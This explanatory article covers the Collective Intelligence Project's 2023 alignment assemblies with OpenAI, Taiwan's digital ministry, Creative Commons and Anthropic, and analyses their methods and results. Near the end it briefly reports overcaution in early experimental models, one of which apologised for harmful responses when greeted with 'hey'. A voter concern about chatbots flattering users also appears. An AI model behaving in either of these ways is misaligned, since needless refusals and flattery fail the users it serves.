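# The Collective Intelligence Project's alignment assemblies: the idea and the 2023 programme

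## What alignment assemblies are and how they were meant to influence AI

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is a US nonprofit that designs and tests ways for the public to take part in decisions about powerful new technologies. In 2023 it ran a series of "alignment assemblies". Typically, members of the public said which risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worried them most, or which rules a chatbot should follow, and an organisation with some power over AI agreed to hear or use the answers. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean the problem of making a system act on human intentions and values. CIP's founders were asking whose values those should be and how to find out.

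### Founders and white paper

Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded CIP. Siddarth, a political economist, had worked on data cooperatives and Covid policy, and in Microsoft's Office of the CTO. Huang had been a research engineer at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In OpenAI's *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), a recorded conversation with both founders, Huang described an earlier study in which people chose principles for AI from behind a "veil of ignorance". This is the philosopher John Rawls's device for choosing rules without knowing one's own place in society.

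Longterm Wiki's *Collective Intelligence Project* dates CIP's founding to late 2022 and its public launch to 6 February 2023, while Andresen's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (2023) dates the founding to 2023. The earlier year fits better with Huang's statement to Scott, in *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*, that CIP was about a year old in mid-2023. At the launch, Siddarth, Huang and Jasmine Wang published a white paper and promised to prioritise pilots over papers.

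The Collective Intelligence Project's white paper defines collective intelligence as the way a group sets shared priorities and carries them out. Markets, courts, corporations and nation-states are all examples. Huang took the emphasis on carrying out priorities from DeepMind, where researchers judged an agent by whether it reached its goals as well as by what it knew. By that measure, a world that understands climate change but fails to act on it has too little collective intelligence.

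The paper's main argument concerns a "transformative technology trilemma". People who think about governing technologies such as AI, CIP argued, assume that they must trade away one of three goods: progress in what the technology can do, participation by the public, or safety from disproportionate risks. CIP saw three ways of failing:

- "Capitalist acceleration" gives up safety for progress. Companies develop the technology with private money, and the public takes part only as customers and investors. CIP credited this path with decentralised decisions and real investment in science, but feared weak oversight of, say, a start-up using gene editing on pathogens.
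- "Authoritarian technocracy" gives up participation for safety. A few trusted bodies control the technology and monitor everyone else. China's zero-Covid policy was one of CIP's examples, both of strict control and of the protests and abrupt reversal that can follow it.
- "Shared stagnation" gives up progress for participation. Its supporters want local control and strong regulation, in some cases a halt to investment, and they risk losing medical advances and nuclear power.

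CIP argued that the rival camps accept the trade-off between the three goods too early. It claimed that better ways of deciding could serve all three, or at least let people make the unavoidable trade-offs on evidence. This differs from a trilemma in the strict sense, which holds that nobody can have all three goods at once. The white paper illustrates CIP's diagnosis with examples but does not test it. It also describes the camps broadly, since many people who favour antitrust law want more innovation.

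CIP proposed two remedies. The first was better "value elicitation", meaning methods for finding out what large groups want and combining their conflicting answers. The second was new institutions for building technology, such as a "CI corporation" whose investors would accept a cap on their returns. In CIP's view, knowing what people want achieves little if the organisations building the technology have no reason to act on it. Alignment assemblies belong mainly to the first remedy. They worked with existing companies and ministries, so they depended on those organisations' willingness to listen.

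### What happens in an assembly

The white paper mentioned the idea only as a plan for a "citizen's assembly" on language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project introduced the name "alignment assembly" in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*. "Alignment" meant aligning technology with collective values, and "assembly" meant bringing ordinary people together for a conversation that they help to steer. Hong and Tarkowski (2024), writing from outside the organisation, defined an alignment assembly in *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons* as a survey combined with a conversation, meant to inform policy and the development of technology.

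In the procedure Huang described to Scott, the organisers first pick a decision they want to affect and check that public input could improve it. They then choose the participants, the question and the tool, in that order. Afterwards they combine the answers, bring some participants together with engineers and researchers at a roundtable, and publish a report.

The usual tool is a wiki survey, an online survey in which participants vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The organisers write "seed statements" so that the first participants have something to vote on. CIP used two wiki survey platforms, All Our Ideas and Polis. On All Our Ideas, a participant sees two statements and picks one. On Polis, a participant agrees, disagrees or passes on one statement at a time. The Polis software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that all the groups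 support.

In early 2024, for example, Open Future, Creative Commons and Fundación Karisma ran an assembly with CIP's advice on the design. Hong and Tarkowski report that its survey began with 23 seed statements and that participants submitted 188 more. The organisers rejected 71 of these as irrelevant, mistaken or repetitive, which left 140 statements in total, on which 265 people cast 13,327 votes. Participants therefore wrote most of the statements they voted on, but the organisers had a good deal of control over which ones were included.

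### The theory of change

CIP's theory of change, the steps by which its work was meant to influence AI, begins with the concentration of power. CIP listed the bodies that decide where AI goes: the laboratories, the companies that supply them with chips and cloud computing, their investors, and policymakers. With so few decision-makers, a very small nonprofit can hope to have influence by persuading one of them. However, the laboratory must have room to choose. The outlet Democracy Technologies raised a doubt about the whole approach, which is that a company racing its competitors may agree with the public and still release the product.

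The public must also have something useful to say. Siddarth told Democracy Technologies that many people in the technology industry think it does not, but that every process CIP ran had drawn thoughtful answers. Huang argued that a few researchers cannot know how people everywhere are using a new technology, or how it is affecting them. Neither founder thought the public could usefully answer every question. Siddarth told Andresen's OpenAI audience that it is not useful to ask the public to design evaluations, the tests developers use to measure a model's behaviour. People can name what they fear and experts can judge what is testable, but someone has to translate those fears into tests without losing their meaning. CIP had to trust its own staff and its partners to do that.

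Choosing which public to consult is difficult. In the conversation that OpenAI recorded, Huang pointed out that a survey of users might reach only enthusiasts, while the people whom AI will affect most are hard to identify in advance. For its work with OpenAI and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, CIP settled on representative samples of Americans, which left out people elsewhere who use the same products.

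CIP wanted each consultation tied to a concrete decision. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), its report on the OpenAI assembly, calls this a key principle. In that assembly, CIP asked about risks because OpenAI and others could build evaluations for the risks people named, and because building a test for manipulation does not prevent anyone from building one for bias. But people may care most about something the chosen decision does not cover. CIP acknowledged that it could not always foresee which recommendations would be relevant, and the leading concerns in the OpenAI process were largely outside the scope of evaluations.

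Next, the decision-maker had to commit itself in advance. CIP called such a partner a "committed audience". OpenAI agreed to join a roundtable with participants and to consider and respond to the report, but it did not agree to adopt anything. This was weaker than the aim Huang had described to Scott, which was to get the decision-maker to commit to implementing public input. It was also weaker than CIP's announcement on its *Alignment Assemblies* page that the outcomes "will be used" to inform evaluations and release criteria. A promise to respond relies on embarrassment, because the company has to explain itself in public if it ignores what people asked for. The company can escape that pressure with a vague but friendly response. Anthropic made a firmer promise, to train a small experimental version of Claude on the public's principles.

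Finally, quick pilots were meant to make the practice normal. CIP wanted to work in months, whereas public debate about a technology often takes decades, and hoped that others would copy the method. Huang imagined a protocol that anybody could run, with pooled results that campaigners could use to show companies and governments what people in many places had asked for. Siddarth hoped that public input would eventually be "encouraged or mandatory". But running a pilot demands much less of a company than accepting a rule that binds its products. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, found clear evidence that major AI companies had explored such methods but little sign that they had meaningfully adopted them.

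### Partners and money

Siddarth told Democracy Technologies that CIP began with AI companies because they were already making the consequential decisions, and that it would pursue other routes at the same time. Downes (2024) criticised this choice in *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons*, agreeing that traditional democratic procedures capture public opinion on complex issues poorly but worrying that bypassing them would give commercial interests too much influence.

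CIP guarded against that mainly by running the consultations independently. According to Democracy Technologies, CIP took no money from the developers and kept editorial control. It also drew up partnership principles for its work with industry. In the OpenAI report, CIP recommended that companies have third parties run consultations under memoranda of understanding containing such principles. The alternative it suggested was some other independent safeguard, such as the charter of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. Such memoranda usually record intentions without creating a legal duty. Control of the consultation also ends with the report, and the partner decides what happens to the results afterwards.

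Foundations paid for the work. The Ford Foundation approved $100,000 of core support in June 2023, and the Future of Life Institute's *Collective Intelligence Project* (2023) page records a recommended grant of $150,000 for the assemblies project. One Project supported the OpenAI process. CIP's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) also thanks the Omidyar and Robert Wood Johnson foundations, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Google's charitable arm and its Jigsaw unit. Google was not a partner in the 2023 assemblies, but it develops AI, so CIP was independent of its partners' money but not of the whole industry's. CIP's current policy excludes commercial contracts but allows charitable donations, which leaves room for such gifts. In September 2024, according to TIME, Huang moved from CIP to the Anthropic team that had worked on the assembly.

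### The 2023 programme

CIP's roadmap for 2023 lists five processes. Dates for the same process can differ by months because some pages date the consultation and others the report. The OpenAI survey ran for two weeks in June, and the report came out in October. CIP had scheduled the work on model behaviour for September. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) dates Anthropic's account of that work to 17 October 2023, and the academic paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, followed in 2024. A transcript on SayIt, a Taiwanese archive, mentions Polis in connection with the first assembly.

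| Date | Partner | Question | Tool | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | None named; participants came from the White House's Summit for Democracy | How will generative AI affect democracy? | Polis | To gather opinions; no specific decision named |
| June 2023; report October 2023 | OpenAI | Which risks of language models does the US public want to measure and reduce? | All Our Ideas, then a roundtable | Evaluations, release criteria, standards and regulation |
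| Mid-2023 | Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs | How should government policy respond to generative AI? | A version of vTaiwan, an existing public consultation process | To structure a government "Ideathon" and feed into policy over the next year |
| Planned for September 2023; report October 2023 | Anthropic | Which principles should AI follow? | Polis | To train an experimental model |
| October 2023 | Creative Commons | How should it respond to AI training on works under its licences? | Meeting in person | To guide the organisation's response |

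The Summit for Democracy pilot had no decision attached to it, so it tested the survey more than the theory of change.

### The comparison with citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot, usually to resemble the population. Its members hear from and question experts, debate over several days or weekends, and then make recommendations. Democracy Technologies wrote that CIP's processes fell short of this standard. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic took place online and covered only the United States, the Anthropic sample left out people with no prior knowledge of AI, and it was unclear what effect the results would have. Hong and Tarkowski, who used the alignment assembly method themselves, called citizen panels a related but more advanced form of deliberation.

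A vote on a statement records the opinion a person already holds, whereas people in a citizens' assembly can change their minds after hearing evidence or listening to someone a policy would hurt. About a thousand people voted in the OpenAI process, and six of them joined the roundtable.

Another complaint is about who sets the question. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024), which critiques OpenAI's separate grants for experiments in "democratic inputs", argues that if developers fix a model's purpose beforehand, the public participates in aligning it in name only. It cites the scholar Jack Stilgoe, who prefers citizens' assemblies that would discover people's real concerns in an open-ended way. CIP helped shape the call for the OpenAI grants, and its own rule of starting from a concrete decision is open to the same criticism. A wiki survey partly addresses this, since participants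 can add concerns that the organisers never thought of, but they still cannot change which decision is being considered.

Huang's defence, as told to Scott, was that citizens' assemblies are useful but too slow and expensive for the many smaller decisions that a company like OpenAI has to make. CIP later put the cost of an in-person deliberative poll at $1–2 million and of a global assembly at more than $10 million. The Future of Life Institute's grant for the whole assemblies project would have covered at most about a seventh of the cost of one in-person deliberative poll.

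Siddarth accepted that the pilots were imperfect, telling Democracy Technologies that CIP chose to show that public input "can be done" and improve the method later, rather than spend ten years trying to design a perfect process. That is a fair answer to people in the industry who thought the public could not contribute at all, but it does not settle the complaint about deliberation, because neither the OpenAI nor the Anthropic process tested whether the same people would have given the same answers after a weekend of briefing and argument.

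## Assemblies that advised OpenAI, Taiwan's government and others

For the OpenAI assembly, the Collective Intelligence Project recruited a sample of 1,000 Americans in June 2023 that matched the census in age, gender, income and region. It told them that their answers would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. Participants used the All Our Ideas platform to complete a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public" and stopped at "I want to make sure". They chose between ready-made endings and could also write their own.

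The final pool held 136 statements, 92 from CIP and 44 from participants. CIP wanted answers that could lead to evaluations, so it wrote its seed statements under three headings: what kind of harm a language model might do, who would suffer it, and how to measure and reduce it. The last heading included procedural questions, such as who should do the measuring and whether the public should see the results.

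### The vote

All Our Ideas turned participants' choices between pairs of statements into a priority score from 0 to 100. A statement that won 67 of 100 comparisons would score about 67. CIP's report calls the score a ratio of "wins" to "losses" but does not give the exact formula. A literal ratio would give that statement a score of about 2, so the published scores must be close to the percentage of comparisons won, possibly adjusted for statements that few people saw.

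Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the scores centre on 50 whatever people think of the statements. A score of 67 therefore does not mean that 67 per cent of Americans agree. A worry that nearly everybody shares can score below 50 if they feel other worries more strongly.

| Statement (shortened) | Priority score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand what the models are; over-reliance is a huge concern | 67 |
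| There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| There are controls for fact-checking and for detecting hate speech and planned violence | 64 |
| AI helps people and does not hurt them | 64 |
| Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| People do not get too attached to chatbots as partners or friends | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
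| AI models are dangerous and need regulation like that for nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| Get rid of regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

Participants wrote all of the top five statements. If authorship had made no difference, the chance of that would have been about 0.3 per cent. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an account by the operator of All Our Ideas, treats the result as proof that the public expanded the experts' agenda. That is a little overstated, because CIP's headings already covered harm and oversight, and the participants may just have worded these concerns better. Chance may also have helped, because people added their statements during the voting, and a statement with fewer votes is more likely to end up at either extreme. The bottom two statements read like participants' work too.

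CIP also sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores in each. The top three, oversight, understanding and governance, all concern how society should handle risks. Misuse came fourth, ahead of every other category that named a type of harm. "Non-interference", the worry that regulation would be too heavy, came last.

### How well the findings hold up

CIP concluded that people want regulation and "categorically reject" a Wild West. The second-ranked and last-ranked statements support this, but the non-interference category held only three statements, and "get rid of regulations" is an odd ending for a sentence about making AI safe. The comparison with nuclear weapons also ranked third from last, so the vote is much better evidence that people want some regulation than that they want strict regulation.

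The finding that people care more about good governance than about any specific risk depends on averages. Oversight and understanding had five statements each, few enough for one popular statement to shift the average. Governance had 32, which makes its third place more reliable. The category sizes add up to 166, so CIP presumably counted some statements more than once. Three of the five most popular statements were ones CIP gave as examples of concern about misuse, so people who voted for them evidently cared about specific harms as well.

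It is harder to judge how much participants cared about over-reliance, because the winning statement covers both understanding AI and depending on it, and a vote for it does not show which part people liked. CIP suggested tests for over-reliance under a different category, "cognitive impact", which covers effects on abilities such as critical thinking. That category ranked twelfth of 15, though it held only three statements.

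One of the low scores may mean the opposite of what it seems to, because CIP printed the statement about repetition without the "not" that its author probably intended. If voters saw it in that form, they were rejecting a flattering chatbot rather than showing indifference to flattery.

CIP set its moderation criteria in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive or irrelevant statements, and statements it "could not action on", such as one that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". A team looking for evaluations to build had reason to drop that statement, since no test of a model could address it. But this left people who objected to AI as such with no way to say so, and the results describe what Americans wanted on the assumption that development would continue.

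### The roundtable and OpenAI's reply

CIP chose the six roundtable members from people who had said they wanted to take part. It contacted the first few to respond and spoke with them for 15 to 30 minutes to check that they were serious and available. The six were therefore keener than the average voter. They could explain the results, but they did not represent the other 994.

The participants gave the best evidence on over-reliance, because they described it in themselves. One woman who used ChatGPT daily compared it to satellite navigation, which she said had left people unable to memorise a route, and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Another participant feared that governments would come to rely on models that decide better than people do, and that people would lose control over their lives. A third, who had thought he could teach his chatbot, learned during the meeting that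 chatbots do not generally learn from conversations with their users.

From the survey and the roundtable CIP drew six recommendations:

- Companies should monitor the effects of their models after release and publish their plans for doing so.
- Researchers and companies should build evaluations for over-reliance, for example by testing how often users accept false information from a model compared with the same information from a person.
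- Companies should show that they enforce their rules on acceptable use. CIP pointed to judges in six countries who had used ChatGPT in writing decisions, although OpenAI's policy ruled out high-risk government decision-making.
- They should share data on how people actually use the models with researchers and government bodies.
- They should explain in plain language how chatbots work.
- Companies, governments and civil society should set up lasting forums for public input.

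Only one of the six is mainly about evaluations, the decision that CIP had built the process around.

OpenAI responded in writing, as promised, and CIP printed the reply in the same report. OpenAI agreed that over-reliance needed "more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation". Otherwise it listed things it was already doing: the discussion of over-reliance in its GPT-4 documentation, its grants to ten teams working on democratic inputs, and its network of outside testers. It said it was committed to research and partnerships in line with the recommendations. It named no new evaluation, set no date, and did not mention release criteria, although Andresen had written a month earlier that the June pilot would inform them. OpenAI had also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, but the published findings cover only the sample of 1,000.

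### OpenAI's later surveys

OpenAI later consulted the public on a narrower matter: the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gave a much fuller account. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Participants, who did not read the Model Spec, each saw between 5 and 20 invented requests on contentious subjects, ranked four possible answers to each request and explained the ranking.

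OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The figure may somewhat overstate how closely the Model Spec itself matches participants' views, since OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how it interpreted the rules.

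OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes: an automated process and having a researcher read the responses. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated process missed this. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and was less likely to change the more fundamental rules. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

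One change OpenAI adopted clarified its rule on political content. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), the old text allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new text allows political content for a broad audience even when it concerns a particular politician or party. This was the public's clearest effect, but it was a change in wording on a point where OpenAI already agreed with them. Participants also made requests that OpenAI did not adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists two: political messages tailored to their audience, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass targeting of individuals, and erotica for consenting adults, which it put off for more research.

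There is no documented link between this survey and the 2023 assembly, and OpenAI's contributors and acknowledgements do not include CIP or its founders. There may be an indirect link, since CIP had helped shape the call for OpenAI's democratic-inputs grants, and OpenAI's forum hosted a talk in April 2024 called *Collective Alignment: Enabling Democratic Inputs to AI*. CIP had recommended that companies work with third parties on such consultations, but OpenAI ran the survey itself, selected the requests and decided what to adopt.

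*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) later used the same data, turning the participants' reasons into about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 requests. In tests on new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring answer of a pair a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The criteria make it easier to see why people disagree with a model, but OpenAI is not obliged to side with those people.

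### Taiwan's 2023 assembly

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs joined the project on 25 May 2023. Audrey Tang, then the minister, was also part of the team behind the assemblies. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023), the ministry under Tang started the project with CIP at the Summit for Democracy that March. This made the ministry a very willing audience for CIP, but it also means that much of the testimony about the Taiwanese assemblies' success comes from Tang, who helped create them.

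The first stage ran on Polis, where 403 people had cast 8,591 votes on statements about generative AI by 1 August, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops*. Of those who voted on each statement, 95 per cent agreed that AI-generated content should carry labels showing its sources, and 92 per cent wanted public servants to be trained before using AI at work. Of the 48 people who saw the statement that government use of AI was trustworthy, 36 per cent agreed, 5 per cent disagreed and most took no side. Percentages are less reliable for statements with so few voters, such as the only one with 100 per cent agreement, which had 27.

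The ministry commissioned a centre at National Chengchi University to analyse the votes and run two workshops, in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September. The centre drew six topics from the survey: AI inside government, regulation, telling true information from false, open data, intellectual property, and education and human thinking. Each workshop began with a short play. In one scene, an employee enters a photo competition with an image made partly by AI, and a judge discovers that it borrows from other people's work. Participants then spent the morning discussing the benefits and dangers of AI at tables of ten, including two facilitators, and the afternoon discussing what the government could do.

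The workshops were closer to a citizens' assembly than the OpenAI process was, because people argued face to face with experts present. But the participants were much less representative. The 95 participants had volunteered or accepted an invitation, over 60 per cent worked in digital technology or design, and about 87 per cent were under 50. Many had taken part in the ministry's Ideathon, a competition for policy ideas, and the workshops were partly meant to shape the rules of the next one.

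Their recommendations included regular public hearings, compulsory marking of AI-generated work, better teaching about AI, and human involvement in any AI-assisted decision. They also asked whether workers or employers would gain from the time that AI saves. The organisers' assessment is inconsistent. They said the participants were sufficient to serve as a "legitimate foundation and primary reference for national governance", yet elsewhere they advised more diverse recruitment next time and admitted that many participants did not fully understand AI. They also wrote that any effect on policy was "yet to be determined".

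There is little evidence that the assemblies had an effect. The cabinet published its guidelines on generative AI in government around the time of the workshops, too early for the findings to have shaped them, and it was already drafting a basic law on AI when the Ministry of Digital Affairs joined CIP in May. The ministry later mentioned the assemblies in connection with its work on AI evaluations, for which it planned a stakeholder meeting on whether existing tests met society's expectations.

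Tang, the minister, made a more specific promise in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*, saying that the discussions would help to adjust a language model and promote an AI of Taiwan's own. A year later Tang said the process had produced a "constitutional document". Such a document could guide a model's training, but neither statement shows that anyone trained the model on it or that the model's answers changed.

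### The 2024 assembly on information integrity

In its next deliberation, the ministry asked citizens how AI could help protect the integrity of information online. A ministry official said in SayIt's *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX* (2024) that the deliberation had finished in March 2024. Citizens discussed four subtopics and spent much of their time on how to balance self-regulation by the big platforms against government oversight, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*.

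In July 2024, four months after the assembly, Taiwan's legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which dealt with a related problem. Among other things, the Act requires large online advertising platforms to verify who is behind an advertisement. The assembly may have influenced the law, but the government had its own strong reasons to act against fraud. Proving influence would require more evidence, such as a provision that legislators took from the citizens' recommendations and would otherwise have left out.

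The method at least stayed in use after its first trials. Tang has since said that the ministry also held an assembly on AI in the public sector and now holds one for every category of AI risk, with people harmed by that kind of AI.

### The Summit for Democracy and Creative Commons

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran its first pilot at the Summit for Democracy, where it used Polis to ask participants how generative AI would affect democracy. The participants came from governments and civil society groups and had a professional interest in democracy. SayIt lists the first assembly's subject as "polarized views on GPTs", the family of models behind ChatGPT. CIP's page about the pilots directs readers to results from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not to any from the summit. The summit's most useful outcome was probably the partnership with Taiwan.

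Creative Commons, which writes licences that let people share their work freely, held its assembly in person at its global summit in October 2023. Participants from its community discussed how the organisation should respond when companies train AI on works under those licences. Creative Commons could act on their answers through its licences and guidance, though copyright law determines how far a licence can control training. A later edition of the Collective Intelligence Project's OpenAI report lists Creative Commons as a partner and links to the assembly's report, which Creative Commons published on its website in early 2024.

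## The assembly with Anthropic that trained a model on public principles

Anthropic kept its promise to train an experimental model on rules that members of the public had proposed and voted on. Anthropic and CIP called the method Collective Constitutional AI. The method gave the public a more direct role than the OpenAI assembly had, because Anthropic used the participants' words to train the model.

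Developers often adjust a language model by having people compare its answers and then training it to produce the kind they prefer. The model's values then come from thousands of separate judgements that outsiders cannot inspect. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's alternative, the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. An AI grader compares two possible answers to each prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from the list, and the developer trains the model to give answers of that kind. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites as an advantage that the public can read and debate the principles. CIP chose the method for much the same reason, and because changing the text offered a direct way to change the model. Anthropic's staff had written Claude's existing constitution, and the company admitted that this gave developers an "outsized role" in choosing Claude's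 values.

### The participants and their statements

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race, because they depended on the company's demographic tools.

The organisers admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this screening, many people had submitted off-topic or meaningless text. The paper, *Collective Constitutional AI*, defends the screening by noting that 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it by March 2023. That defence is weak, because hearing of a product takes much less interest than reading about the technology and discussing it at home. The screened public was probably much smaller than 58 per cent of adults, and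 it left out people who will meet chatbots at work or in a government office but have never taken an interest in them.

Participants read in the instructions that their rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior" and that the AI would be "widely used". Anthropic trained a model on the rules, but Democracy Technologies reported that the public could not use it.

Participants voted on Polis and could add their own statements after casting 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. CIP moderated the statements without Anthropic, using criteria much like those of the OpenAI assembly, and kept 275. It removed, for example, a request that the AI should report illegal activity, which no constitution could fulfil. Anthropic conceded in its post on the project,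 also called *Collective Constitutional AI*, that reasonable people could disagree with some of the removals. One of them was a proposal to keep AI away from people with a criminal record.

### How Polis measures agreement between groups

To form opinion groups, Polis first uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and places each person on a flat map along those directions. It then uses k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each person to the nearest of several group centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. Members of a group may differ in age, race or party. In this assembly, Polis found two groups, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants.

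The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), which for a statement *s* is:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all groups g

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group *g* agrees with statement *s*. With two groups, the score is the product of their two probabilities. A "pass" counts against a statement as much as a "disagree" does, and the size of a group does not affect the score.

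Suppose that one group has 80 per cent of the voters and the other has 20 per cent. Two statements can have the same overall support and very different scores:

| | Agreement in large group | Agreement in small group | Overall agreement | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 95% | 50% | 86% | 0.475 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

Only the second would have entered the public's constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. The researchers arrived at that number by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, splitting the public's statements into ideas as well, and taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas from the public too. They knew that the training worked with a constitution of roughly that length and wanted the two constitutions to be comparable. This was sensible for an experiment, but the cut-off was not chosen as a standard of sufficient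 agreement, and more of the public's statements would have got in if Anthropic had written a longer document.

The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If Polis had divided the voters into three groups and each had agreed at a rate of 86 per cent, the second statement would have scored 0.64 and failed. Chance also affected whether statements near the cut-off passed. The 275 statements drew at most about 140 votes each on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. A share of 85 per cent measured on 50 votes has a margin of error of about ten points.

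### What the rule kept out

Two of the statements left out had majority support but divided the two groups. Democracy Technologies reported that 56 per cent of voters agreed with "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" and 25 per cent disagreed. The other statement, that AI should address historical injustices and systemic biases, had 58 per cent for and 27 per cent against.

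The cut-off was high enough to exclude both statements even if their support had been spread evenly across the two groups. With 56 per cent support in each group, the first statement would have scored 0.31, far below the cut-off. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each to pass.

Both were also seed statements. So were the two that Anthropic gave as examples of conflicting demands without consensus, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The best-known disagreements in the results are therefore about sentences that the organisers wrote. The researchers thought it unlikely that the seeds had made a material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But at least nine of the 21 seeds appear, merged or reworded, in the public's constitution,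 and five of those nine came from Anthropic's own constitution.

There was little disagreement over most statements. The researchers calculated a "polarization index", which is 0 when everyone votes the same way and 1 when agreement and disagreement are equal. The median statement scored 0.25, while the statement on marginalised communities would score about 0.69.

The main argument for requiring agreement across groups is that everybody gets the same chatbot, and a large group that resents one of the principles may reject the whole process. CIP's *Community Models*, a later account of its work with smaller communities, says the rule protects against 51 per cent of people overruling the other 49. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, which is not quite right, because even a group with 80 per cent of the voters could not pass a principle alone.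 But the rule protects only minorities that Polis detects. People with disabilities, for example, might be spread evenly across both groups, and then no separate score would record their objections.

The argument against requiring agreement across groups is that leaving a principle out is not neutral. Without a rule about marginalised communities, the rest of a model's training determines how it treats them, which suits the people who voted against the rule. The requirement also favours statements too vague to oppose. Under the public's constitution, the grader must choose the response that "is most worthwhile" and the one that "has the most good qualities", which gives it very little guidance. In later projects, CIP found that people easily agree that an AI should "be fair" but find it much harder to define what that means in practice. Agreement across groups is a reasonable test for rules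 that will bind everyone, but it leaves developers to decide the contested questions, where they most lack a mandate.

### From statements to a constitution

Three researchers independently merged overlapping statements, then settled their differences by discussion. For example, they turned ten statements about bias and objectivity into four. Merging stopped an idea from gaining weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's versions, but it also discarded evidence of what people cared about most. Anthropic was unsure whether this was the right trade-off. It had not merged overlapping principles in its own constitution, where the word "harmless" appears six times.

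The researchers then reworded each statement as an instruction to the grader. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They tried to change as little as possible, but the format turns prohibitions into comparisons, so the public's statement that the AI "should not say racist or sexist things" became an instruction to choose the answer that does so least. The finished document had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's.

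The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts, by the researchers' count. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour to encourage more often than bad behaviour to avoid. Participants seem to have written most of it from scratch, while Anthropic had drawn on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* contains both full texts, which show other differences. Anthropic's list ends with fifteen principles that mostly concern threats to humanity and an AI's own wishes for power, identity or survival, while the public's has only a handful on these subjects. Anthropic also had four principles against offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures. The public's constitution,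 which came from an American sample, has none, although one of the seed statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives.

The voting and merging did not settle what a model should do when principles conflict. One of the public's principles favours the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", and another favours the least toxic response. People voted on each statement separately, so the results do not show which one they would have given up. The researchers left such trade-offs to the model and acknowledged that these decisions need much more human input.

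### The two models

Anthropic trained a Public model on the public's constitution and a Standard model on its own constitution. Both were the size of Claude Instant, the company's smaller commercial model, and were trained with the same data, settings and random seeds, so only the constitutions differed. Anthropic called the first versions of both "annoying". One replied to "hey" by apologising for its harmful earlier responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness.

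| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge and language understanding) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

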